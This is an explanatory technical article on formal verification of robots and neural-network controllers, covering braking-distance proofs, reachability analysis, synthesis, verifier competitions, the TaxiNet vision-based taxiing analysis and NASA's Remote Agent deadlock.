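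They wrote the requirement in differential dynamic logic, where *F* → [*program*] *G* means that every run of the program that starts with *F* true ends with *G* true. Replacing the square brackets with angle brackets changes "every run" to "some run", which is the form needed to show that a robot can reach a goal. The program can also make arbitrary choices. For example, the controller tests an arbitrary obstacle, so the proof covers the nearest one without a list of obstacles.

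The clearance test has to allow for a robot that accelerates for the whole control period before it brakes. Such a robot covers

*εv* + *aε*²/2 + (*v* + *aε*)²/2*b*

which is the earlier clearance formula in another form. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 and acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a control period of 0.1 seconds, that is 1.31 metres.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round of the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that the gap exceeds *v*²/2*b*, the distance the robot needs to stop. On a straight line the argument goes as follows:

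1. The robot starts at rest and clear of the obstacle. Its stopping distance is zero, so the invariant holds.
2. If it brakes over a distance *s*, the gap shrinks by *s* and so does the stopping distance. The invariant still holds.
3. If it stays put, nothing changes.
4. If it accelerates, it has passed the clearance test, which leaves a gap longer than the new stopping distance even after a full control period.
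5. A gap that exceeds the stopping distance exceeds zero, so the robot never touches the obstacle.

Curves make the proof harder because the exact position on an arc involves sines and cosines. Mitsch and colleagues avoid solving for that position by proving that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position, whatever curve it takes. This is simpler but more cautious. The robot measures distance along two fixed axes, so an obstacle on the diagonal may have to be up to 1.85 metres away before the robot may accelerate.

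If a polished floor halves the braking to 1 metre per second squared, as the wet leaves did for the delivery robot, the required clearance rises to 2.41 metres. A controller that still uses the old value is no longer safe. Step 2 fails because each metre travelled while braking now reduces the stopping distance in the invariant by only half a metre. The theorem holds for every positive *b*, so the remedy is to give the controller the correct value. Mitsch and colleagues suggest using either the minimum in the brakes' specification or the braking available on the current terrain. With *b* set to 1, a robot with 1.31 metres of clearance may accelerate only at speeds below 1.42 metres per second.

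Moving obstacles require more room and more assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues prove several versions of safety, and the clearances below come from applying their formulas to the same robot at 2 metres per second.

| Guarantee | Assumption about obstacles | Clearance, normal floor | Clearance, polished floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never touches an obstacle | They stand still | 1.31 m | 2.41 m |
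| The robot never touches one while it is moving | They move at up to 1 m/s | 2.46 m | 4.61 m |
| The robot also leaves others room to stop | In addition, they react within 0.5 s and brake at 1 m/s² | 3.46 m | 5.61 m |

The middle guarantee allows the robot to stop right in front of a cyclist, who then cannot avoid it. The last one rules this out, but only if the cyclist reacts and brakes as assumed. Extra caution also slows the robot. Mitsch and colleagues calculate that, in one configuration, a robot may pass through a doorway at 0.61 metres per second if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 if obstacles can move at 1 metre per second.

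Figures taken from a theorem also need checking. For a robot and obstacles that all move at 1 metre per second, with acceleration and braking of 1 metre per second squared and a control period of 0.05 seconds, the formula for moving obstacles gives a clearance of 1.70 metres. The paper's table lists 0.61 metres, the value for stationary obstacles.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove that a robot can reach a waypoint by a deadline. If the waypoint region is 10 metres away, the approach speed is 1 metre per second, and braking and acceleration are those of the normal floor, the deadline must be longer than 11.6 seconds. But this theorem covers a different controller, which is not allowed to brake at arbitrary times, and the model contains no moving obstacles. A reviewer who finds a safety theorem and a deadline theorem in the same file should check that both describe the controller on the robot.

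The researchers proved the theorems with the tool KeYmaera, which completed 85% of the steps automatically. People had to supply the invariants, which the researchers call crucial, and simplify some of the arithmetic. Luckcuck considers theorem proving harder to learn than the other methods he describes, and its results harder to explain to people without a mathematical background.

### Reachability analysis

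A reachability tool computes a set that contains every state the system can get to from a given set of starting states. Suppose the robot begins to brake somewhere in the first 10 centimetres of a corridor, at 1.9 to 2.1 metres per second, and its braking lies between 1.8 and 2.2 metres per second squared. The tool can follow the extremes half a second at a time:

| Time | Speed | Position |
|---|---|---|
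| 0 s | 1.9 to 2.1 m/s | 0 to 0.10 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.8 to 1.2 m/s | 0.67 to 0.93 m |
| 1.0 s | 0 to 0.3 m/s | 0.82 to 1.30 m |
| 1.5 s | 0 m/s | 0.82 to 1.33 m |

The positions are rounded outwards, since rounding inwards could exclude a state that the robot can reach. No run goes beyond 1.33 metres, so a wall at 1.4 metres is safe. With a wall at 1.2 metres, the computed set overlaps the wall, so the tool cannot confirm safety. In this small case, a fast robot with weak brakes can in fact hit the wall. In larger problems, the computed set usually also contains states that no run reaches, so an overlap may be a false alarm. Using smaller time steps, or shapes more complicated than ranges and boxes, reduces the excess but takes longer to compute.

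Unlike the braking theorem, this result covers only one set of numbers and a limited time. However, it did not require finding an invariant, and the calculation can be repeated for a new situation. Luckcuck and colleagues list an application of reachability analysis to two automated cars on a three-lane road with a wrong-way driver. The equations of motion can limit the choice of tool. Mitsch and colleagues considered KeYmaera better suited to robots than SpaceEx, a reachability tool that focuses on systems with piecewise linear equations.

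### Controllers that are correct by construction

Synthesis starts from the specification and a model of what the robot and its surroundings can do, whereas verification starts from a finished controller. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that synthesis returns either a strategy that satisfies the specification or evidence that no such strategy exists.

One method treats the problem as a game against the environment. At the road crossing, the robot can go or wait, and the light can change at any time the model allows. The tool starts from the bad state, in which the robot is on the road at red, and works backwards, deleting every choice by the robot that could lead there. Going on red is unsafe because the light may stay red, and going on old green is unsafe because the light may change, but going on new green is safe. Waiting is always safe, so the tool also needs the liveness requirement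 to produce a robot that crosses. The result is the same rule the engineer found by reading the counterexample.

If the light may turn red at any moment, as in the first model, waiting is the only safe action, so the robot can never satisfy both requirements. The tool then returns the light's winning strategy, which is to turn red whenever the robot sets off. The engineer can see from this strategy which assumption is missing.

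A synthesised controller satisfies the formula as written, even if the formula contains mistakes. For example, a requirement might be "if the path is clear again and again, the robot delivers". A robot that parks across its own path makes the first half false, so it satisfies the requirement without delivering anything. A human programmer would be unlikely to think of this, but a search through all strategies can find it. Engineers can prevent it by using only assumptions that the robot cannot break.

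Many synthesis methods adapt algorithms from model checking, so they also suffer from state explosion. Luckcuck describes planners that look only a short distance ahead to keep the search small. Such a plan is correct only up to its horizon, so someone has to show separately that the robot will still have a safe move when it gets there.

### Verifying the parts separately

Compositional verification reduces the number of states to check by verifying each component separately. Three components with 1,000 states each have up to a billion combined states, but only 3,000 when taken one at a time. Engineers state what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees, prove that it meets its guarantees under those assumptions, and then show that the components' guarantees satisfy the assumptions.

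Suppose the robot's sensor is guaranteed to report every obstacle within 3 metres. The braking controller needs to know of every obstacle within its clearance, plus 0.1 metres for possible error in the robot's estimate of its own position. On a normal floor with people walking about, this total is 2.56 metres, so the proofs for the sensor and the controller can be combined. They can't be combined on the polished floor, because the total there is 4.71 metres, which exceeds the sensor's guaranteed range.

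Circular arguments are another danger. The claim "the planner is correct as long as the brakes are, and the brakes are correct as long as the planner is" is true even when both fail. The reasoning becomes sound if the correctness of each part's next step depends only on what the other has done so far, because then neither part can be the first to fail.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report that the driverless car stuttered in the middle of an intersection because of an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of its planned paths. A later analysis found no inherent flaw in the software design. If the steering controller's specification had included the missing assumption, the sharpest turn the controller could follow at each speed, checking the planner against that limit could have exposed the conflict.

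Different methods can verify different parts of a system. An earlier team used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that a C program correctly implements the obstacle-avoidance algorithm, but argued only on paper that the algorithm keeps the robot safe. Mitsch and colleagues later proved safety for the algorithm together with the robot's motion, but not for the program. They regard the two results as complementary. To combine them, someone must still check that both describe the same algorithm.

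If engineers can't verify everything, Luckcuck advises applying formal methods to the components that matter most for safety, where possible. He recommends explicit logical rules for the main decisions because tools can inspect them. He also recommends an architecture that stops errors in learned components from spreading, since neural networks are much harder to verify. Clean divisions are hard to find in practice, though. Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 project, who verified the operating-system kernel, as saying that the interfaces between pieces of a proof were rarely small or stable.

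### Which methods people use on robots

The table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | What it returns | What it assumes | Size of system | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | "Holds", or a trace that breaks the requirement | A finite model that includes all relevant behaviour | Small or heavily abstracted, as states multiply with each part | Engineers who can write a model and a formula |
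| Probabilistic model checking | A probability, or its best and worst values | As above, with correct probabilities | Usually smaller, because it also has to solve equations | The same, with data for the probabilities |
| Theorem proving | A proof for all values of the symbols | Correct equations and bounds | Infinitely many states, limited by human effort | Specialists |
| Reachability analysis | A set that contains every reachable state | Correct equations and numerical ranges | Few continuous variables, limited time | Control engineers with a suitable tool |
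| Synthesis | A controller, or evidence that none exists | A complete specification and a fair model of the environment | Often smaller than for model checking | Engineers who can write a complete specification |

Research that applies formal methods to robots mostly uses model checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024, selected from 20,764 search results. Of the 181 papers, 130 used model checking, 18 used theorem proving, 17 synthesised plans and 15 synthesised controllers. The review reports an increase in synthesis and probabilistic verification. Theorem proving has also become more common in recent years, perhaps because it can compensate for the limits that state explosion places on model checking. Thirty-one papers (17%) combined several formal methods, compared with 13% in the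 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues.

Most of this work concerns decisions rather than motion. The model consisted of states and transitions in 117 papers and of differential equations in only 12. A robot's software may therefore have been "formally verified" using a model that leaves out braking distances.

Azaiez and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their counts. Their search terms named model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification, so papers on those methods were easier to find. They also used broader sources and terms than the earlier survey, which makes the rise from 13% to 17% hard to interpret. The counts measure what researchers publish, which may differ from what companies use.

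### AI-written proofs

Theorem proving has remained rare because it takes so much work. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and Donaldson reports that its main proofs are about 165,000 lines long, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. The work took around 20 person-years, and a later addition to the kernel required about one more person-year of proof. Donaldson also cites a study suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a requirement twice as long would need a proof four times as long.

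Partly automatic tools change the manual work of verification but don't eliminate it. With Dafny, an engineer annotates the program and an automatic solver searches for the proof. Luckcuck reports that researchers used Dafny to verify three safety properties of the grasping algorithm for a robot arm that collects debris in orbit. But according to Donaldson, just renaming a variable can make a successful proof of this kind fail, and engineers at Amazon Web Services found that such fragility delayed the release of a verified product.

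Language models began to change how much work these proofs take in 2025 and 2026. In Donaldson's experience, the leading models of late 2025 were suddenly much better at formal proof. With their help he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before. This is one person's experience, and he was already an expert in formal methods. He has since joined Keystone, a project funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that aims to build verified software with AI.

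In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had held back. The model proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4, but on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects outside seL4.

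Automatically proving half the theorems may save less than half the work, because the remaining theorems may be the hardest. The researchers also gave the model the relevant definitions and earlier results for each theorem, whereas in a new project people would first have to work out which intermediate results they need. *PROMISE* (2026) points to evidence that automated proof becomes much less effective in large developments whose parts depend heavily on each other. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), which also tests its method on seL4, adds that writing the specifications takes immense human effort too, and automating the proofs does not reduce that effort.

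Nobody has to trust the language model, because a conventional program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof and rejects any invalid one. Zhang and colleagues counted a proof only if the checker accepted it without errors and it contained no placeholder for a missing step. But the checker cannot establish whether the theorem is the right one, so the specification still needs its own review.

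These measurements concern software, but a robot also needs proofs about motion. Donaldson finds that language models are very good at producing invariants, which Mitsch and colleagues had to supply by hand, so the models could plausibly save similar effort on motion proofs. The braking value would still have to come from measurements of the floor.

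## Systems that contain neural networks

The braking theorem of Mitsch and colleagues assumes that the distance to the obstacle is known. A robot that relies on a camera often gets that distance from a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of parameters that training has adjusted to fit examples. Engineers have no written rules to check, and in many cases they also can't write a precise requirement for what the network should do.

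### Why pixels resist specification

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), explains that temporal logic requires a labelling function. This function lists the basic conditions that are true in each state of the model. Engineers can easily write one for "the robot is at the kerb". For "the image contains a pedestrian", the state is the image, and a small colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers. The function would have to pick out every arrangement of those numbers that shows a person, including someone in a raincoat or half hidden by a van, but exclude a person on a poster. Engineers use a neural network for this task because they cannot write such a function by hand.

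What they have is a collection of images that people have labelled. They can use these to measure how often the network is right.

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can try to prove any property they can state in numbers. For images, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel of a labelled image changes by at most a small amount. This matters because a barely visible change can make a well-trained network misclassify an image. If the inputs are physical quantities, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft, engineers can state the property as an ordinary requirement.

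### Bound propagation on three neurons

A network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries either to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition, or to find an input that doesn't.

Suppose a very small network sets the speed of the delivery robot. It reads the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle in metres and has two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

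*h*₁ = max(0, *d* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 2)

*v* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The robot stands still at a distance of 1 metre, reaches 1 metre per second at 2 metres and goes no faster beyond that. Its speed *v* must never exceed 1.5 metres per second at any distance from 1 to 3 metres.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. If *d* lies between 1 and 3, then *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between −1 (0 − 1) and 2 (2 − 0). This range includes values above 1.5, so the verifier can't confirm the requirement. But no distance produces an output of 2, because that would require both the largest *h*₁, which occurs at 3 metres, and the smallest *h*₂, which occurs at 2 metres or less.

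Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping *d* in the formulas. On this range *h*₁ is exactly *d* − 1. The graph of *h*₂ has a bend at 2 metres, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. Any line *s*(*d* − 2) with a slope *s* from 0 to 1 stays on or below the graph, which gives

*v* ≤ (*d* − 1) − *s*(*d* − 2)

With *s* = 0 the bound is still 2. With *s* = 1 the distance cancels out and the bound is 1, which proves the requirement. Current verifiers search for good slopes automatically. The line (*d* − 1)/2 lies on or above the graph, which proves in the same way that *v* is never negative.

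In a deep network, some slack usually remains whatever the slopes, so verifiers also split the problem into cases. Here, if *h*₂ is zero, then *v* = *d* − 1 and *d* is at most 2. If *h*₂ is positive, then *v* = 1. Both cases meet the requirement. Fifty neurons that could each be zero or positive would give more than 10¹⁵ combinations. A good verifier rules out large groups of them at once, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

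### How far the verifiers reach

Researchers hold an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks, and the organisers run every tool on computers of equal cost. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools for 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and case splitting.

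The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. Its verification problems range from changes to a single pixel to slight changes to every pixel. Size alone doesn't reliably indicate difficulty, and the tools can't necessarily handle every network in the competition. The benchmark for vision transformers, the type of network behind many recent vision systems, uses models with at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. These models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The benchmark allows each colour value to differ from the test image by one brightness step out of 255.

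A successful proof means the network's answer doesn't change within that one step. The answer may still be wrong for a photograph taken in the next street, and the proof doesn't cover a wet lens, which changes the pixels by far more than one step.

Verifiers can also have bugs that produce false proofs, and the competition's organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, took second place. Its rank is some evidence that it rarely produces false proofs, but a safety argument needs stronger support, such as a second verifier or a proof that a separate program can check.

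Rounding causes another difficulty, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic but computers round. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, but gave full points if its output missed by no more than 0.0001. They did not penalise a tool that claimed a proof in such a case, so two opposite answers could both earn points. An engineer can reduce the risk from rounding by proving a slightly stricter requirement, such as a limit of 1.49 metres per second instead of 1.5.

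Some researchers include a model of the camera in the proof. In one benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. For the proof, a second network generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so engineers can state requirements about positions instead of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it doesn't cover glare on a wet taxiway if that network never produces it.

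### A network in the control loop

Each decision changes the network's next input, so a bound on one output isn't enough to determine where the machine ends up. Closed-loop verification therefore alternates, at every decision, between bounding the network's output and using reachability analysis on the machine's motion.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly comparison of tools that do this. In one of its 12 problems, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of a car following another car that suddenly slows down. The following car must stay at least 10 metres behind, plus the distance it would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. It starts 79 to 100 metres behind, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, so the required distance is initially about 52 metres. The requirement covers five seconds, in which the network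 makes 50 decisions. All four tools proved that the car meets the requirement, taking 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

Other problems were much harder.

| Task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Steady a quadrotor's altitude | CORA proved it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and 1,024 subsets of starting states. JuliaReach succeeded only for starting ranges 100 times narrower. |
| Balance a pole on a cart | CORA proved it after shrinking each of four starting ranges to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the original set. |
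| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | No tool proved it for the full set of starting states. |

The simulated spacecraft behaved well, but the computed set of reachable states kept growing. Each round of the computation adds some states that the system cannot reach, and these carry over into the next round. If each round made the set 2% wider, it would be 2.7 times too wide after 50 rounds and about 20,000 times too wide after 500, which is the number of decisions the pole controller makes in ten seconds.

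The verdict can also depend on assumptions outside the network. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a network brings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and in that model the same network fails. In another problem, a network advises a pilot how to avoid a second aircraft. For one initial rate of descent, the tools proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst. An engineer who cites such a proof has to say how the pilot will respond.

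Designers can make a network easier to verify by training it on sets of states instead of single points. For a robot that steers around an obstacle, this cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2. Even so, none of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons or 12 inputs, and the inputs are all measurements such as position and speed, not camera images.

### TaxiNet: probabilities in place of the camera

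Boeing has worked on an experimental system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes 216,000 numbers as input. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed the whole loop without analysing the network's internal calculations.

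The same position can produce many different images, depending on light and weather, so the estimate for that position varies too. The researchers therefore treat the camera and the network together as a random device that takes the true state and returns an estimate. They obtained its probabilities from 11,108 labelled images by counting how often the network gave each answer for each true state. Engineers call such a table of counts a confusion matrix. For the heading it looks like this:

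| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

The probability that the network outputs "left" when the aircraft is heading right is 211/1,972, or 10.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9.3% to 12.1%. This error is dangerous because the controller may respond by turning the aircraft further right. For position, the network confused left and right in 8 of 11,108 images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues' remark that it doesn't confuse the left of the centre line with the right is nearly true of position, but it isn't true of heading.

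The researchers did the same for the position, which they divided into five classes, and combined both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, like the one for the delivery robot at the crossing and the gate. They gave the model checker PRISM two questions in PCTL:

P=? [F *cte* = −1]

P=? [F *he* = −1]

The first denotes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway at some point, meaning that its distance from the centre line (the cross-track error, *cte*) exceeds 8 metres. The second denotes the probability that its heading error *he* exceeds 35 degrees. The model uses the value −1 to mark these failures. In this model a failure is possible from every state, so its probability over an unlimited run is 1, and the results are useful only for a stated number of steps.

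The first steps can be worked out by hand from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. Because of misreadings, the controller correctly goes straight only 61% of the time, and turns left 12% of the time and right 27%. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. The controller then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which counts as turning too far in the model. The chance of that sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. The first column below extends this calculation to three steering actions, and the second repeats it with the researchers' run-time guard.

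| Within three steering actions | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Aircraft turns too far | 1.71% | 0.76% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise found lower failure probabilities with the guard. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyze a horizon of 30 steps. None of these probabilities would be acceptable for an airliner, but the model is coarse. For instance, it counts any second turn in the same direction as exceeding 35 degrees. The comparison between the columns is therefore more informative than the percentages.

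All these figures rest on counts from a limited sample, so the researchers also used FACT, a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the whole system's probability of failure. The intervals, computed at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, were narrower for the system with the guard. The calculation was so demanding that they could cover only the three steering actions in the table within two hours. They also had to leave out every misreading that never occurred in the data, such as "right" for an aircraft heading left, although zero cases in 2,101 images are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14%. They were able to run a smaller calculation with and without such misreadings, and the results differed very little.

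### What the guard adds

The guard is a set of rules about the values of neurons inside TaxiNet. The researchers extracted these rules from a separate set of 5,554 images by training decision trees to predict when the network would be wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule with eight conditions matched 755 of those images, and the network was wrong on every one. In operation, the system discards an image that matches a rule and takes another.

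Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. Among these, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and position accuracy from 62% to 66%. The two confusion matrices show that the guard removed 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong headings, or about a third, along with 840 correct ones. It removed a larger share of the dangerous errors, 135 of the 211 images in which the network mistook right for left.

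If too many images in a row fail, the system gives up and goes into a safe state. Each image fails with probability 0.179, so with a limit of three failures the chance of giving up would be 0.179³, or about 0.6%. The published model uses a limit of ten, which lowers the chance to about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude from such small probabilities that the mechanism works well.

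This multiplication is valid only if image failures are independent of each other, and in fog they aren't. Suppose fog is present 10% of the time and makes 95% of images fail, while 9.3% fail in clear air. The overall failure rate is still 17.9%, but the chance of three failures in a row is 8.6%, and the chance of ten is 6%, almost two million times the earlier figure. Taking another picture helps against a passing reflection but not against a cause that lasts longer than the ten attempts. The model also assumes that the aircraft doesn't move between attempts.

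The Markov chain also assumes that misreadings are independent from one step to the next, but a shadow across the taxiway could make the network output "left" several times in a row. The controller would then turn right each time, and the true risk would be higher than the calculated one.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state their main assumption, that the 11,108 images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. If the images came from dry days at one airport, the probabilities would not apply in rain or at another airport. Confidence intervals don't account for such changes, because they allow only for the limited sample size. An engineer who reuses the result has to show that the new conditions match the old ones, and keep checking this in operation.

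The approach grew out of DeepDECS, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, which uses confusion matrices to synthesise controllers. This could improve on the existing controller, which turns right whenever the estimate is "centre line, heading left". In the heading table, 2,139 (49%) of the 4,360 images that TaxiNet labelled "left" showed an aircraft heading straight. A synthesis tool that accounts for such errors might produce a controller that goes straight instead. DeepDECS didn't calculate confidence intervals, so its guarantees depend on the estimated probabilities being exact.

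### Robots controlled by vision-language models

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a single network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the red part in the bin" and produces the movements directly. OpenVLA, a widely used example, has 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many as the largest model in the competition's vision transformer benchmark. Manganaris and colleagues observe that learned policies became useful by growing more complex, but that this growth also appears to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

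Researchers can still prove properties of small learned controllers. Besides computing reachable sets, they can train a second network as a certificate, a function of the robot's state that must decrease along every possible motion. If a verifier confirms the decrease throughout a region, the robot settles as intended. One such problem in the 2026 competition involves a flying robot that moves in two dimensions, and its network has 275 parameters. Even in this problem, another small network models the robot's physics, so someone must separately show that the model resembles the real robot.

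For larger policies, researchers often resort to falsification, a search for situations in which the policy violates its specification. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification, like testing, gives no guarantee when it finds no violation. Some verifiers use conformal prediction, which calculates bounds on the outputs from sampled inputs, and these bounds hold with a stated probability. This works on larger networks, but the bounds cover only most inputs like the sample rather than every input, so the method again requires TaxiNet's assumption about the data.

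Another option is to have the model write a plan instead of moving the robot directly. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters to turn an image and an instruction into a behaviour tree, a diagram of actions and conditions that specifies what the robot does when a step succeeds or fails. The actions and conditions come from a short list that includes "move to this pose", "close the gripper" and "check that the object is in the gripper". A conventional program can inspect the tree before the robot moves, for example to confirm that the arm always approaches an object from above.

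That check covers the form of the plan, but doesn't establish that the tree does what the person asked, that the red part is at the position used in the plan, or that "close the gripper" works on a slippery part. Adami and colleagues take object positions from a separate perception system and basic movements from an existing library. The perception system and the library each need evidence that they work, and a person still has to write the safety rules and judge whether the plan fits the instruction. A policy that produces movements directly has no such tree to inspect.

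Large models also make the timing assumptions of a proof harder to meet. In *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) list safety and verification among eight barriers to running such models on a robot's own computer, alongside limits on memory, heat and timing. They report that some policies which generate movements by repeated refinement make only one or two decisions per second, although a simplified version raised the rate from about 1.5 to more than 60. Under Mitsch and colleagues' clearance formula, their ground robot, moving at 2 metres per second on a normal floor, would need 3.33 metres of clearance at 1.5 decisions per second and 1.05 metres at 60.

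Engineers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the large model out of the proof. Because the braking theorem holds for any curve, a VLA policy could choose the curve while a small, fast program applies the clearance test and brakes if the policy is late. Engineers would need to verify only the small program, but that program still needs the distance to the obstacle. A laser scanner can measure the distance directly, within known error bounds. If a neural network estimates it from camera images, the guarantee again depends on how often the network is wrong.

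## How a verified system can still fail

A wrong distance from a camera is only one way for a robot to fail despite a correct proof. Engineers use the guarantee *A*, *M* ⊨ *S* to support a larger claim, that the machine will do what people want in the place where it is used. That claim can be false in five ways.

| What breaks | Example | How the failure shows | Later check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
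| The specification misses what people wanted | The robot leaves insulin in full sun | People complain, but the record satisfies every formula | Reviewing example runs with users |
| The model omits part of the system | The planner's model has no steering limit | The robot does something that no run of the model can do | Physical tests compared with the model |
| The world violates an assumption | Wet leaves halve the braking | A measured value leaves its assumed range | A runtime monitor |
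| The code or the proof tool differs from what engineers verified | An update changes the controller after the proof | The program breaks a property that the proof covers | Repeating the proof for each release, and giving the tool a claim it must reject |
| The property holds but the task is not done | The robot never leaves the depot | No violations and no deliveries | A liveness proof, or a count of completed tasks |

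A record of the failed trip can narrow down the cause. The engineer first checks the specification against the recorded run. If it holds, either the specification missed something or the robot did not do its task. If it fails, the engineer compares the recorded conditions with the list of assumptions. If all the assumptions held, the engineer replays the run in the model. If the robot's controller issued a command that the modelled controller would not have, the fault is probably in the code. If the commands match but the robot moved differently, the model leaves out some physics. If the model reproduces the whole run, including the violation, the proof is wrong and the tool that accepted it may be faulty.

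This search works only if the record contains the right quantities. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model a condition they don't know about, and are unlikely to have recorded it either. They also want methods that can distinguish a system outside its operating conditions from one whose model describes those conditions wrongly. A system outside its operating conditions should stop or turn back, while one with a wrong model needs a better model.

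### The Remote Agent deadlock

NASA's Remote Agent was an AI program that took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999. One part made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the Executive two years earlier.

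In April and May 1997, the group turned about 3,000 lines of the program into a 500-line model for the model checker SPIN. The model covered the lock table, in which a task reserves a condition such as "camera on" so that no other task can switch the camera off. One requirement was that every task releases its locks before it ends. The other was G(*broken* → F *informed*), which means that whenever a reserved condition fails, the tasks that rely on it are eventually notified.

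The Executive violated both. The group found five errors. Four arose when tasks interleaved in an unexpected order, and the fifth only wasted effort. The developers thought testing would probably have missed them. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, but SPIN usually searched each version in 20 seconds or less.

One of the errors was in a background task that compared the lock table with the state of the spacecraft and slept when nothing had changed. The task checked for new events and then went to sleep, so an event that arrived between the two steps did not wake it. The group recommended making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

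Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999 and achieved 70% of its objectives. By 7 a.m. the next day, the Executive had stopped carrying out commands. Two of its tasks had fallen into the same trap, in a different part of the code:

1. The first task saw no new events and decided to sleep.
2. Before it fell asleep, the second task signalled an event. Nobody was waiting yet, so the signal had no effect.
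3. The first task went to sleep, waiting for an event that had already happened.
4. The second task waited for a signal that the first would send only after waking up.

The rest of the spacecraft was working normally. Engineers found the cause that afternoon, and a six-hour run on Friday achieved the remaining objectives. They also wrote a patch, but the mission decided not to install it because it hadn't been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

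The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing or in thousands of runs on the ground. Even 3,000 runs without a deadlock would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one in 1,000. The timing of tasks also depends on the computer and its other workload, so the deadlock rate on the ground is weak evidence of the rate in flight.

After the failure, the Ames group tried to find the error without help from the engineers who had fixed it. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, a second team modelled them, and within a weekend the model checker found the deadlock. The group already knew that an error existed and roughly which communication it involved, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which weakens the result as evidence for the method.

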